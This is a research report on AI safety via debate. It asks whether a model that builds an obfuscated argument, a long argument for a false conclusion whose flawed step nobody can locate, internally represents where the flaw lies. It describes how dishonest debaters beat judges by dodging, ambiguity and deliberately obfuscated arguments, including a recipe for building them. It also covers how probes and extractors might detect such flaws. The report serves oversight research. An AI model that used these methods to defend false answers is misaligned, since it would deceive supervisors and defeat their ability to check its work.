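# Whether a model that builds an obfuscated argument internally represents where its flaw lies

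## What is an obfuscated argument, and what could its builder know about the flaw?

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which some step is wrong, but nobody can find out which, whether by checking steps or by questioning those who argue over it. The term comes from AI safety research, where the worry is that a capable AI system could defend a false answer with such an argument and a human supervisor would have no way to catch it. Since researchers can inspect a language model's internal computations, they might instead look for the flaw inside the model that built the argument. Whether there is anything to find depends on what the model could know about the flaw. No published experiment seems to test this directly by reading a model's internals while it knowingly builds an obfuscated argument, so the evidence comes from theory and from experiments on related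 cases.

### Debate, and how dishonest debaters came to win

The problem arose in work on debate, a proposed way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The paper uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible considerations, but that path is informative because each debater has a strong incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated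 as an empirical question. They also proved that under perfect play a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they would always know where the lie is.

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 testing debate with people in place of machines. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two debaters who understood a physics question argued about it before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short conceptual puzzles that need little mathematics. In one of them, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays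 the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It later used a short test to select judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. In August 2020 Barnes, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, advertised for outsiders with good physics and a talent for deception to try to beat the trained honest debaters.

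The dishonest side won in several ways, and the team repaired the rules after each. In free-text debates dishonest debaters simply dodged, by pretending not to understand a question or by changing the subject. The team answered with structure: each debater splits an argument into a few claims, the next round deals with one disputed claim only, and so on down until the dispute is small enough for the judge. Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air inside it, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air, and a debater could switch meanings from one claim to the next. Cross-examination dealt with that. The honest debater puts a question to a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, a copy with no idea which answer will be convenient later. (Human debaters had to approximate this with teammates or by backtracking.)

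These repairs rely on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is, as Barnes explained in an April 2021 interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. A layperson listening to two physicists cannot tell whose argument contains the error, but the physicists can. The rules therefore let the debaters choose which part of the argument to examine, with a small deduction from their score for choosing. A debater who knows where the error is exposes it and regains the lost points, while one who is bluffing finds nothing and does not regain them.

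In the remaining case, the honest debater does not know where to look for the flaw. This happened unplanned in a debate about two pipes squirting water, in which Barnes played both sides. Ignoring friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and so the longer jet. Barnes, who had made this argument, was fairly sure it was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

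### The definition, and its honest twin

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know is false. The argument fails because of a small number of wrong steps, but it is so large that a naive search is unlikely to find one. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, so the honest debater can do no better than assign a small probability of error to each step. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could build such arguments deliberately by combining many claims whose truth they could not judge themselves, and that this worked for every physics question the team had been studying.

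Honest arguments can look the same as obfuscated ones. A correct argument may also be long and conjunctive, meaning that it needs nearly every one of its steps to hold. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains a mistake they can't locate, just as an honest debater would say of an obfuscated argument. The honest side could respond by showing the judge that any flaw would have been found by now. That may work for a short proof. In physics, the case often depends on an expert's sense that, say, energy arguments tend to be cleaner than arguments about forces. Experts acquire that sense by solving many problems, and it is hard to justify to a layperson in a debate.

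The judge therefore has little evidence for choosing between the arguments, because every step they examine in the honest argument is right, and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees for comparison. Each already had around thirty nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater at such a leaf, a judge often needs to be at least 99% sure of a statement about physics, which is probably unrealistic. Yet these small disagreements can add up to complete disagreement about the conclusion. If thirty independent steps each had a 96% chance of being right, all thirty would be right only about 29% of the time.

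Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the finding by experiment. They had constructed a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice. A reader of the December post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. There are no win rates to cite. The work describes the phenomenon well and gives worked examples, in which "nobody could find the error" means that a few motivated people could not find it.

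*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem more precisely, in computational terms, as one where a dishonest debater can use little computation to force an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem in order to win. Under this definition, the flaw stays hidden because neither debater can feasibly locate it, rather than because they overlooked it.

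Their partial remedy no longer requires the opposing debater to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into *q* subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability, and the prover must then pick out a probability that is too high or too low. Suppose that exactly one subclaim is false and neither debater can do better than guess which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/*q* chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is most likely true, in which case the estimate is off by only 1/*q*. The prover, who built the argument, therefore gets almost no reward because it can't locate the flaw either.

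The theorem requires an honest prover's argument to be *stable*. Stability with parameter ρ means that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict assembled from them is wrong with probability at most ρε. (Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the first version's definition.) A majority vote among studies, two thirds of which favour a drug, has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all *q* of its subclaims to hold has ρ = *q*, because *q* separate chances of error can add up to *q*ε. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for a debate with *d* levels, so it shrinks quickly as ρ grows. Long conjunctive honest arguments, which Barnes and Christiano could not tell from obfuscated ones, are therefore still the hard case.

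### Four things a builder could know

Call the model that produces the argument its builder. There are four things it might know about what it has built:

1. The conclusion is false.
2. The argument is unsound, meaning that at least one step is wrong.
3. The wrong step lies in a certain region, such as the first half.
4. A particular step is the wrong one.

An argument can be unsound even when its conclusion is true, as in a bad proof of a true theorem. But if the steps together imply the conclusion, and the conclusion is false, then at least one step must be wrong. This inference is short however long the argument is, and it doesn't show which step is wrong. In the case of the pipes, Barnes also had a more direct reason to distrust the argument. Any correct argument for unequal jets had to include friction or some other loss of energy, and Bernoulli's principle assumes that there is none.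 This reason also applied to the argument as a whole and didn't identify the wrong step. A *global signal* is information inside a model that the conclusion or the argument is wrong, without any indication of where, while a *location signal* is information about which step is wrong.

A builder that could always say which half of an argument contains the flaw could find the exact step by asking itself again about that half. Ten answers would narrow a thousand steps to one. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Asked to break this down, the debater claims five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then two primes above 5 and up to 10, when the only one is 7. The honest debater knows at each split which part contains the error, and after two splits anyone can see it.

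Knowing that some step is wrong is logically different from there being a step that one knows to be wrong. Write K for "the builder knows that":

- K(there is a step *i* such that *i* is wrong)
- there is a step *i* such that K(*i* is wrong)

Knowing which step is wrong entails knowing that some step is wrong, but not vice versa. Philosophers call this the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains it with W. V. Quine's example of a person who believes that someone is a spy. The person may merely think that spies exist (*de dicto*) or may suspect someone in particular (*de re*), and only in the second case do they have anyone to report to the police. The two readings differ in whether "there is" falls inside or outside the scope of the belief.

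*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives an everyday case of an author who has checked every statement in a new book and believes each one. The author has also had earlier books corrected, and so writes in the preface that this one surely contains errors. Both attitudes look reasonable, yet the statements and the preface cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively suggested that each belief is rational but the collection is not, and conceded that this may be an unwelcome result.

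A lottery is an even closer match for an obfuscated argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes one with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner, and a person who believes anything that is at least 99% probable. That person believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one of them will win. Henry Kyburg, who raised the problem in 1961, concluded that believing several things separately does not commit one to believing them all together. A builder would be in the same position if it could tell that exactly one of its hundred steps was wrong but not which one. Whether or not Kyburg is right about belief, the builder can consistently give each step a 1% chance of being wrong and be certain that one of them is. It could therefore honestly answer "probably fine" when asked about each step and "no" when asked whether the whole argument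 holds.

### Planted and unlocated flaws

A *planted flaw* is a wrong step that the builder put in deliberately and can point to. The extra prime in the small example and the shifting meaning of "the iceberg", when a debater exploits it on purpose, are both planted flaws. An *unlocated flaw* is a wrong step that the builder knows must exist but cannot point to, as in the pipes example.

In a counting example from Barnes and colleagues, an interval is too large for either debater to count exactly, but both happen to know the correct total. They have only rough estimates for smaller intervals, until the intervals are small enough to count. A dishonest debater who wants to overstate the total by *k* estimates the two halves and spreads the discrepancy evenly over them. On average each half is now too high by *k*/2, and neither debater can tell which half is further off. The dishonest debater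 can do the same with the quarters and each smaller division. An honest debater who chooses blindly between the halves loses about half of the remaining error at every split, so by the time the interval is small enough to count, the claim about it is probably correct. The dishonest debater lied about the total deliberately but never decided where in the argument the error would end up.

The distinction matters for reading the flaw off a model's internals. If a model chooses a step to corrupt, its computation must contain information about that choice, at least while it writes that step. The model makes no such choice when the flaw is unlocated. Telling a model to slip an error into a proof produces a planted flaw, so detecting that error is only weak evidence that unlocated flaws can be detected.

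In the debate proposal, the two debaters are copies of one model, so each, as Barnes and colleagues put it, knows everything the other knows. If the honest copy cannot name the wrong step in the argument, the dishonest copy presumably can't either. The model's internals might still carry information about the flaw's location that neither copy can put into words.

### Reading a model's internals

In this report, a builder knows something if at least one readout reveals it. A *readout* is any way of getting information from the model: its answers to questions, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, a comparison of many sampled attempts at the same problem, or a probe of its hidden states. Different readouts can disagree. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each of its layers. These vectors, typically thousands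 of numbers long, are its *hidden states*.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. To look for a location signal, researchers would collect arguments with every step labelled right or wrong, take the hidden state at the last token of each step, fit the weights on some of the arguments and test them on the rest. To look for a global signal, they would use one label per argument and a hidden state from its end. The method is otherwise the same, so it is worth checking which labels an experiment used before concluding anything about location.

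The usual measure of success is *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three unsound arguments the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound arguments 0.6 and 0.2. The unsound argument scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare the target is. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a location probe with an AUROC of 0.95 will rank about fifty sound steps above the wrong one on average.

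Even a very good score does not show that the model uses the information. The wrong steps in the training arguments may have been longer than the others. Hidden states carry information about length, so the probe can score well by learning length, then fail when the steps are equally long. Or the probe may have found the right property, which the model computes but never uses in what it writes. To test for use, researchers have to shift the hidden state along the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's output changes, for instance whether it starts to object to the step.

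A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a small classifier cannot extract. For example, a hidden state that encodes a large composite number determines that number's prime factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute them on an ordinary computer.

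## Can a model know that an argument fails while nothing inside it says where?

A model can know that an argument fails without representing where, if locating the flaw takes more computation than the model and the people reading its internals can manage. Large composite numbers are the clearest example. A computer can establish within a second that such a number has factors, even when nobody can find one.

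### The factoring example

One simple test goes back to Fermat. If an odd number *N* is prime, then 2^(*N*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *N*. Take 15. Since 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 15, the number 15 cannot be prime. The calculation never touches 3 or 5. For a number of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, a computer needs only about 2,048 squarings, keeping the remainder each time. (A few composite numbers pass this test, and better tests catch them.)

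Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a published 2048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks a number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one of the two claims is false. But an honest debater who reliably knew which claim to attack could factor RSA-2048.

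The example needs a small repair to be exact. The smaller prime *p* of such a number lies below its square root and the larger prime lies above it. So anyone who knows that *N* is a product of two different primes can safely attack the second claim whenever *X* is below √*N*, and the first whenever *X* is above it. Stopping the second claim at the square root closes this loophole:

1. *N* has no prime factor below *X*.
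2. *N* has no prime factor from *X* up to √*N*.
3. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root.
4. Therefore *N* is prime.

The third line is true, and the fourth follows from the first three. Exactly one of the first two lines is false, and which one depends on whether *p* is below *X*.

If some readout of a model could identify the false claim for every *X*, it could be used to find *p*. In the 1870s the economist William Stanley Jevons asked which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know, according to University of Maryland lecture slides. The smaller factor, *p*, must be below the square root, which is about 92,825. When *X* is 46,412, the readout identifies the second claim as false, so *p* is in the upper half of the range. It identifies the second claim again at 69,618, 81,221 and 87,023, and the first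 at 89,924, so *p* is between 87,023 and 89,924. After at most 17 readings only 89,681 is left, and division gives the other factor, 96,079.

The square root of a 2,048-bit number is below 2^1024, so about 1,024 readings would yield a 1,024-bit prime factor. Even if each reading were right only 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 1,024 would be right in about 36% of searches. The searcher can check the result with a single division and start again if it is wrong.

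The same trick works with more steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the complexity theory of debate, describes a dishonest debater who splits the range into many intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. The opponent can do no better than check the intervals one by one.

### A model plus a readout is an algorithm

This reasoning is not specific to numbers. When a language model processes a text, it carries out a fixed series of arithmetic operations, and a probe adds one more weighted sum. Together they form a program that takes in an argument and outputs a location. If the model takes time *t* and the readout takes time *s*, the program takes time *t* + *s*. So if no program can locate the flaws in some family of arguments within time *t* + *s*, no readout that takes time *s* can locate them from the model's hidden states.

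The type of readout doesn't matter, because using a larger probe, questioning the model or comparing a million sampled attempts only adds steps to the program. How the model represents numbers and which layer the researchers look at don't matter either.

More training data would not help either. Researchers can make as many labelled examples as they like by multiplying primes they chose themselves and recording which claim is false, but whatever they train on those examples would still be a fast program. The model cannot have learned the number's factors during its own training, because its weights were fixed before anyone drew the number.

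However, the argument only rules out a readout that works for every *X*. A readout could be right for most values and still be useless for factoring. Someone who knew only which of 1,024 equal slices of the range contained *p* would give the right answer for at least 99.9% of *X*s spread evenly over the range, but would still have roughly a thousand bits of *p* to find. The hardness of factoring does not prove that the slice is hard to find, because anyone can already guess it correctly about once in 1,024 tries. A probe might therefore find the rough region of a flaw but not the exact step, so a high average score would not show that it had found the step.

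### Knowledge as what an extractor can obtain

Cryptographers have defined what it means for a machine to know something it never prints. The definition grew out of work by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s, and Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave it its standard form in 1992. Roughly, a machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called the *extractor*, can obtain the secret by running the machine. The extractor may rewind the machine to an earlier state and send it a different message.

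Claus Schnorr's identification protocol shows how this works. A prover tries to convince a verifier that it knows a secret number *x*. It picks a random number *r* and sends a scrambled version, which commits it to *r* without revealing *r*. The verifier replies with a challenge *c*, and the prover answers with *r* + *cx*, which the verifier can check against scrambled versions of *r* and *x*. One answer reveals nothing about *x*, because *r* is random. But an extractor can rewind the prover to just after it committed to *r* and send a different challenge. Suppose the prover answers 31 to the challenge 2 and 52 to the challenge 5. The difference, 21, is three times the secret, so *x* is 7. The real protocol does this arithmetic with remainders modulo a large prime. Any prover that can reliably answer fresh challenges therefore knows *x* in this sense, however it works inside.

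For an obfuscated argument, the builder takes the place of the prover and the flaw's location takes the place of the secret. The extractor can read the builder's hidden states as well as rewind it. In the factoring example, an extractor that worked for every *X* would, together with the builder, be a factoring algorithm. So by the cryptographers' definition, a builder that was only given a hard-to-factor *N* does not know which claim is false, even though its hidden states encode *N* and *N* determines which claim that is.

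An extractor can also succeed by solving the problem itself. Given Jevons's number, it could compute the factors without using anything from the model. Its success is evidence about what the model knew only if it could not have found the flaw from the text of the argument alone. Researchers can check this by training a second probe of the same size on the text, or on the hidden states of a model with random weights, and comparing the scores.

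### Memorised numbers and chosen primes

Hardness is a property of a family of problems. For any single number, a very short program can print the factors, and the only difficulty is finding that program. A model may have read the factors of a famous number during training, and a probe might well recover them. The argument therefore applies to most, but not all, numbers drawn at random after training.

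It also fails if the builder chose the primes. Jevons chose his, so he could have said at once which of two claims about the number was false, while his readers could not. A model that picks two primes, multiplies them and then argues that the product is prime has the factors in its computation, much as someone who plants a flaw knows which step is wrong. The finished argument would look the same whether or not the model had chosen the primes. So the flaw must be hard to locate even for someone who has everything the builder had, including its random choices and private working.

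*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to use this exception against dishonest debaters. The opponent secretly picks two random primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the product has a factor in some interval. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, the opponent can prove it. A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know", and one of the post's authors replied that they had no useful way to formalise the idea that the two problems are equally hard. The method also needs a problem that someone can generate together with its solution, which is easy for factoring but hard for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions.

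It is less clear how much of this applies to arguments about the physical world. Barnes and Christiano call the factoring case a simplistic illustration and do not expect it to cause problems in a real debate, since the honest side could probably persuade a judge that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring. In their obfuscated physics arguments, they found it unclear at every early branch which half contained the mistake. But nobody has proved that locating those mistakes is computationally hard, and a model that understands physics better might find them.

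In the comments on the complexity post, a reader suggested that obfuscated arguments may only be possible in special circumstances. The error has to be spread thinly over many steps, which is easy with primes but may be hard elsewhere. The reply was that factoring is unusual because there is a very wide gap between having nothing and having a factor. On a task such as finding the best option from a long list, more work keeps producing better answers, so a debater with more resources can expose one who stopped early. If flaws in ordinary arguments are like that, a model's internal signal of where the flaw lies could get stronger as the model uses more computation, without being ruled out at any level.

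### Factoring at the end of 2026

The example depends on factoring being hard, a belief that needed checking in 2026. The record in 2020 was an 829-bit number, which took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core to factor, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, RSA-260, using about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time. Lu estimated the cost at $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). The same month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number in ten days. That took about 30 GPU-years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026).

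AI agents helped in both cases to adapt existing open-source software to GPUs, but neither effort found a substantially faster algorithm. Both relied on the number field sieve, the best known method for large numbers on conventional computers. Its running time grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, which leaves out smaller terms, a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. Scaling up Weis's 30 GPU-years by that amount gives about a trillion GPU-years. A language model can make 1,024 passes over a few lines of text in minutes. A readout that worked for every *X* would therefore be a major breakthrough in cryptography, and there is little reason to expect that training a linear probe would produce one.

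In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, and Elon Musk repeated them. A few days later, the Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported that the rumours had not proved true. Anthropic's result, published on November 30, concerned lattice-based encryption, a different family of methods from RSA. On December 2, the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption systems now in use. It did not name the systems, and an official said that this discovery was separate from Anthropic's published one, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

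*RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* (路老闆, 2026), a Chinese-language round-up dated December 5, found no government, company or research team that had announced a break or weakening of RSA-2048. It also cited a *Financial Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that the undisclosed flaws do not affect RSA. On the public record, factoring 2,048-bit numbers is still far from feasible, but this is not certain while a weakness remains unnamed.

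A quantum computer would change this. In *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, Jacobs describes an estimate by Craig Gidney of Google that fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could factor such a number in under a week. No machine of that size exists. Language models also run on conventional chips, and a readout that used a quantum computer would itself be factoring the number.

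In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow described the result that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. It threatens the argument here less than it might seem to, because the argument never assumed that factoring takes exponential time. The number field sieve is already far faster than that, with an exponent that grows roughly with the cube root of the number's length. The refutation guarantees only that the exponent for 3-SAT grows more slowly than the number of variables, so rewriting a factoring problem as a 3-SAT problem and solving it that way could still be much slower than using the sieve.

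### Searching a proof that must contain an error

If factoring turned out to be easy, other examples could take its place. Complexity theorists study the more general problem of finding an error in a proof that is certain to contain one.

*Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2018) defines a problem called Wrong Proof. The input is a small circuit of logic gates. Given a line number, the circuit produces that line of a formal proof, along with the numbers of the earlier lines from which it supposedly follows. If the line numbers have *n* bits, the proof has 2^*n* lines. For *n* = 100 that is about 10^30 lines, too many to write out, though the circuit can produce any one of them almost at once. Two of the lines contradict each other. Sound rules of logic cannot lead to a contradiction, so at least one line does not follow in the way the circuit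 claims. The task is to find such a line, and any given line can be checked quickly.

Anyone who receives such a circuit knows immediately that the proof is wrong, but this doesn't help them find the error. The evidence that finding it is hard comes from other problems that reduce to Wrong Proof, meaning that a fast method for Wrong Proof would solve them too. In one of these problems, a circuit assigns each of 2^*n* pigeons to one of 2^*n* − 1 holes. Two pigeons must share a hole, but finding such a pair seems to be very hard when the circuit is complicated enough.

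Goldberg and Papadimitriou turn this into a faulty proof with two parts. The first part correctly proves that some pair shares a hole. The second is a false proof that no pair does, built so that anyone who finds an error in it can quickly work out a pair that does. Like the argument that *N* has no factors, the second part is an argument against the existence of something that must exist, and it goes wrong only where that thing is. They construct similar proofs for two other large classes of search problem, and conclude that factoring also belongs to the class of problems that Wrong Proof captures.

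The proof system can be an ordinary one. Beckmann and Buss (2017) studied Frege proofs, the usual textbook style of propositional logic, in which one infers *B* from *A* and "if *A* then *B*", in *The NP Search Problems of Frege and Extended Frege Proofs*. In their setting, a single formula can be exponentially long, so even a missing bracket might be hard to demonstrate. They therefore attach to every bracket a pointer to its partner, so that a few symbols are enough to demonstrate any mistake. The pigeon problem and several of its relatives also reduce to finding errors in these proofs.

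*How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (Thapen, 2025) connects the Frege version with a problem about interrogation. An inspector asks a short series of questions to an adversary who claims to be able to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class from the original debate theorem. The adversary may give false answers as long as they do not openly break certain basic rules. Finding answers that get through the questioning is exactly as hard as finding the error in a Frege proof. Thapen considers this problem plausibly easier than Wrong Proof, which uses a stronger proof system.

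No one has proved that the errors in these proofs are hard to find. An error is quick to check once found, so if P equals NP, which remains an open question, errors can also be found in polynomial time. There is also some reason to think that finding them is easier than the hardest problems in NP. Goldberg and Papadimitriou note that a search problem that always has a solution cannot be NP-complete unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

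The difficulty disappears when someone writes out the whole proof. In *Provable Reductions in TFNP*, Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026) observe that one can then check each line, in time proportional to the proof's length. This matters for language models because they usually write their arguments out. At one second per step, a checker gets through 1,024 steps in 17 minutes. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about debate, noting that with enough computation to check every step, one could have both sides write out their full proofs and run a checker over them instead of holding a debate.

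A written argument of ordinary length can therefore hide its flaw in only two ways. Some of its steps may stand for a great deal of unwritten work. The factoring argument is a few lines long, but its first two lines together cover around 10^308 possible divisors. Or the steps may be hard to judge one at a time, as in the physics arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge grants it. The debater argues for it, then repeats the procedure. After enough rounds, the debater has very likely assumed several false things without knowing that any particular one was false.

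The AKS test always decides correctly and quickly whether a number is prime. In S¹₂, a weak system of arithmetic, a proof that something exists can be converted into a fast program for finding it. Fleming and colleagues recall that if S¹₂ could prove the AKS test correct, factoring would be easy. The proof would have to show that every number the test rejects has a factor, and the conversion would then produce a program that finds one. So if factoring is hard, any proof that the test works must go beyond this kind of constructive reasoning, and it can show that a factor exists without giving a fast way to find it.

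### Why a general sense of soundness would give the flaw away

For arguments that are neither compressed nor about numbers, a simpler consideration limits how a model can have a signal that the argument fails without a signal of where it fails. This consideration is a deduction, not an experimental finding.

Suppose the model that builds a 1,024-step argument has a sense of soundness, a readout that shows whether any given stretch of steps contains an error. Then the model, or anyone with access to the readout, could find the flaw in ten readings by repeated halving.

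The search can still work when some readings are wrong, but it needs more of them. If each reading is right 95% of the time, all ten are right in about 60% of searches. Taking three readings at each stage and going with the majority raises this to about 93%, for a total of 30 readings. That figure assumes that the three readings err independently, which is doubtful if they come from the same model on the same text. Rewording the steps between readings might make the errors more independent.

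So if a builder cannot locate its flaw, its knowledge that the argument fails does not come from an ability to judge the soundness of every part. It may come from the conclusion instead. A builder may know for unrelated reasons that the final claim is false, as the primality test shows for "*N* is prime", without being able to judge the result reached at step 512. If it could reliably judge intermediate results, it could use them to search for the flaw. In a chain where each half depends on the other only through the result at step 512, a false result there means that a step at or before 512 is wrong, and a true one means that a later step is wrong. But the primality test does not show whether *N* has a factor below *X*.

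The other possibility is that the builder does judge the reasoning, but in a way that does not work on parts of the argument. Barnes's objection that the argument about the two pipes left out friction was of this kind. It does not count against the first half, which might be sound reasoning about frictionless water. A signal that adds up many slight doubts would fail on the parts for a different reason. It could pass the threshold for all 1,024 steps but fall below it for each half, because each half contains only some of the doubts.

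Researchers can therefore test a probe that separates sound arguments from unsound ones by running it on pieces of those arguments. If it still works on halves, quarters and eighths, it can help narrow down where the flaw is. A probe that works only on complete arguments may be detecting the conclusion or some feature of the argument as a whole.

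## What should a builder believe about each single step?

A builder that knows its argument fails but cannot find the flaw has to spread its doubt over the steps. How much it doubts each step depends on how confident it was in that step beforehand. In a long argument, the doubt about a single step can be very small.

### A thousand steps

Take an argument with 1,000 steps, each of which the builder considers 99.9% likely to be right. The steps are independent, so finding one wrong would not change the builder's view of the others. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one mistake. The builder then learns by other means, such as a primality test, that the conclusion is false. The steps together would imply the conclusion, so at least one must be wrong, and the chance of a flaw rises from 63% to 100%. For any single step *i*,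 Bayes's rule gives

P(*i* is wrong, given that some step is wrong) = 0.001 / 0.632 ≈ 0.0016.

Each step's chance of being wrong has risen only from 0.10% to 0.16%. The builder is certain that the argument fails, yet it should still bet at odds of about 630 to 1 that any particular step is right. In terms of information, learning that a 63% chance has come true is worth about two thirds of a bit, while picking out one step in a thousand takes about ten bits. (The calculation assumes that a flaw in one step is as likely as a flaw in any other to make the conclusion false.)

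A perfect readout of these beliefs would show certainty that the argument has a flaw somewhere, but the same probability of error for each of its thousand steps. Ranking the steps by that probability would be no better than ordering them at random, so the AUROC within the argument would be 0.5. A probe could do better only if the hidden states held information about the steps that the builder's beliefs left out.

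The same readout can look much better than it is if researchers pool steps from different arguments. Suppose they test it on nine sound arguments and one unsound one, each with 1,000 steps, and the unsound one has a single wrong step. The builder knows which argument is unsound but not which step is wrong, so its doubt is zero for every step of the sound arguments and 0.1% for every step of the unsound one. The wrong step therefore scores above 9,000 of the 9,999 right steps and ties with the other 999, which gives an AUROC of 0.95 even though the builder has no information about the flaw's location within the argument. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each step only with others from the same argument.

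Real builders will trust some steps less than others. Suppose ten steps each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the other 990 each have a 0.05% chance. Once the builder learns that there is a flaw, its doubt rises to about 8% for each of the ten shaky steps and 0.08% for each of the rest. Someone who checked only the shaky steps would find a mistake about 63% of the time, so reading out the builder's doubt about each step would now be useful. But the builder already doubted those ten steps most before it learned that there was a flaw. When steps are independent, learning that a flaw exists multiplies the builder's doubt about every step by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Any signal of where the flaw lies has to come from what the builder knows about particular steps, and a builder that wanted to hide a flaw would avoid steps it found shaky.

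If a builder knows that some step fails, then as a checker confirms steps one by one, the builder should give each remaining step a higher chance of being wrong. After 500 of 1,000 steps are confirmed, that chance is 0.25%. After 900 it is 1.1%, after 990 it is 10%, and after 999 the last step must be the wrong one. A builder that did not know the conclusion was false would stay at 0.1% throughout. Barnes and Christiano built this kind of reasoning into their debate rules. A debater who is sure that claims A and B are not both true, but cannot say which is false, may give A a 50% chance and then give B a 0% chance on the assumption that A is true. Two separate estimates of 50% would look the same as those of a debater who knew nothing about either claim.

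### Barnes's recipe

In the example, the doubt is spread evenly across the steps because each step started out equally likely to be right. Barnes's recipe produces an even spread by design, because the debater repeatedly chooses subclaims that it cannot judge. The subclaims should also be ones an honest debater would make.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that shows exactly what the builder ends up believing. Let F be the false claim to defend. The builder picks a statement A that it considers 50% likely and asserts two things:

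1. A.
2. If A, then F.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false exactly when A is true, and claim 1 is false exactly when A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and the builder has no idea which.

It can defend each claim in the same way. For claim 1 it picks another 50% statement, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". For claim 2 it picks a statement C and does the same. Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and the truth of the chosen statements determines which:

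| A | Other statement | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| True | C is true | If C, then claim 2 |
| True | C is false | If (if C, then claim 2), then claim 2 |

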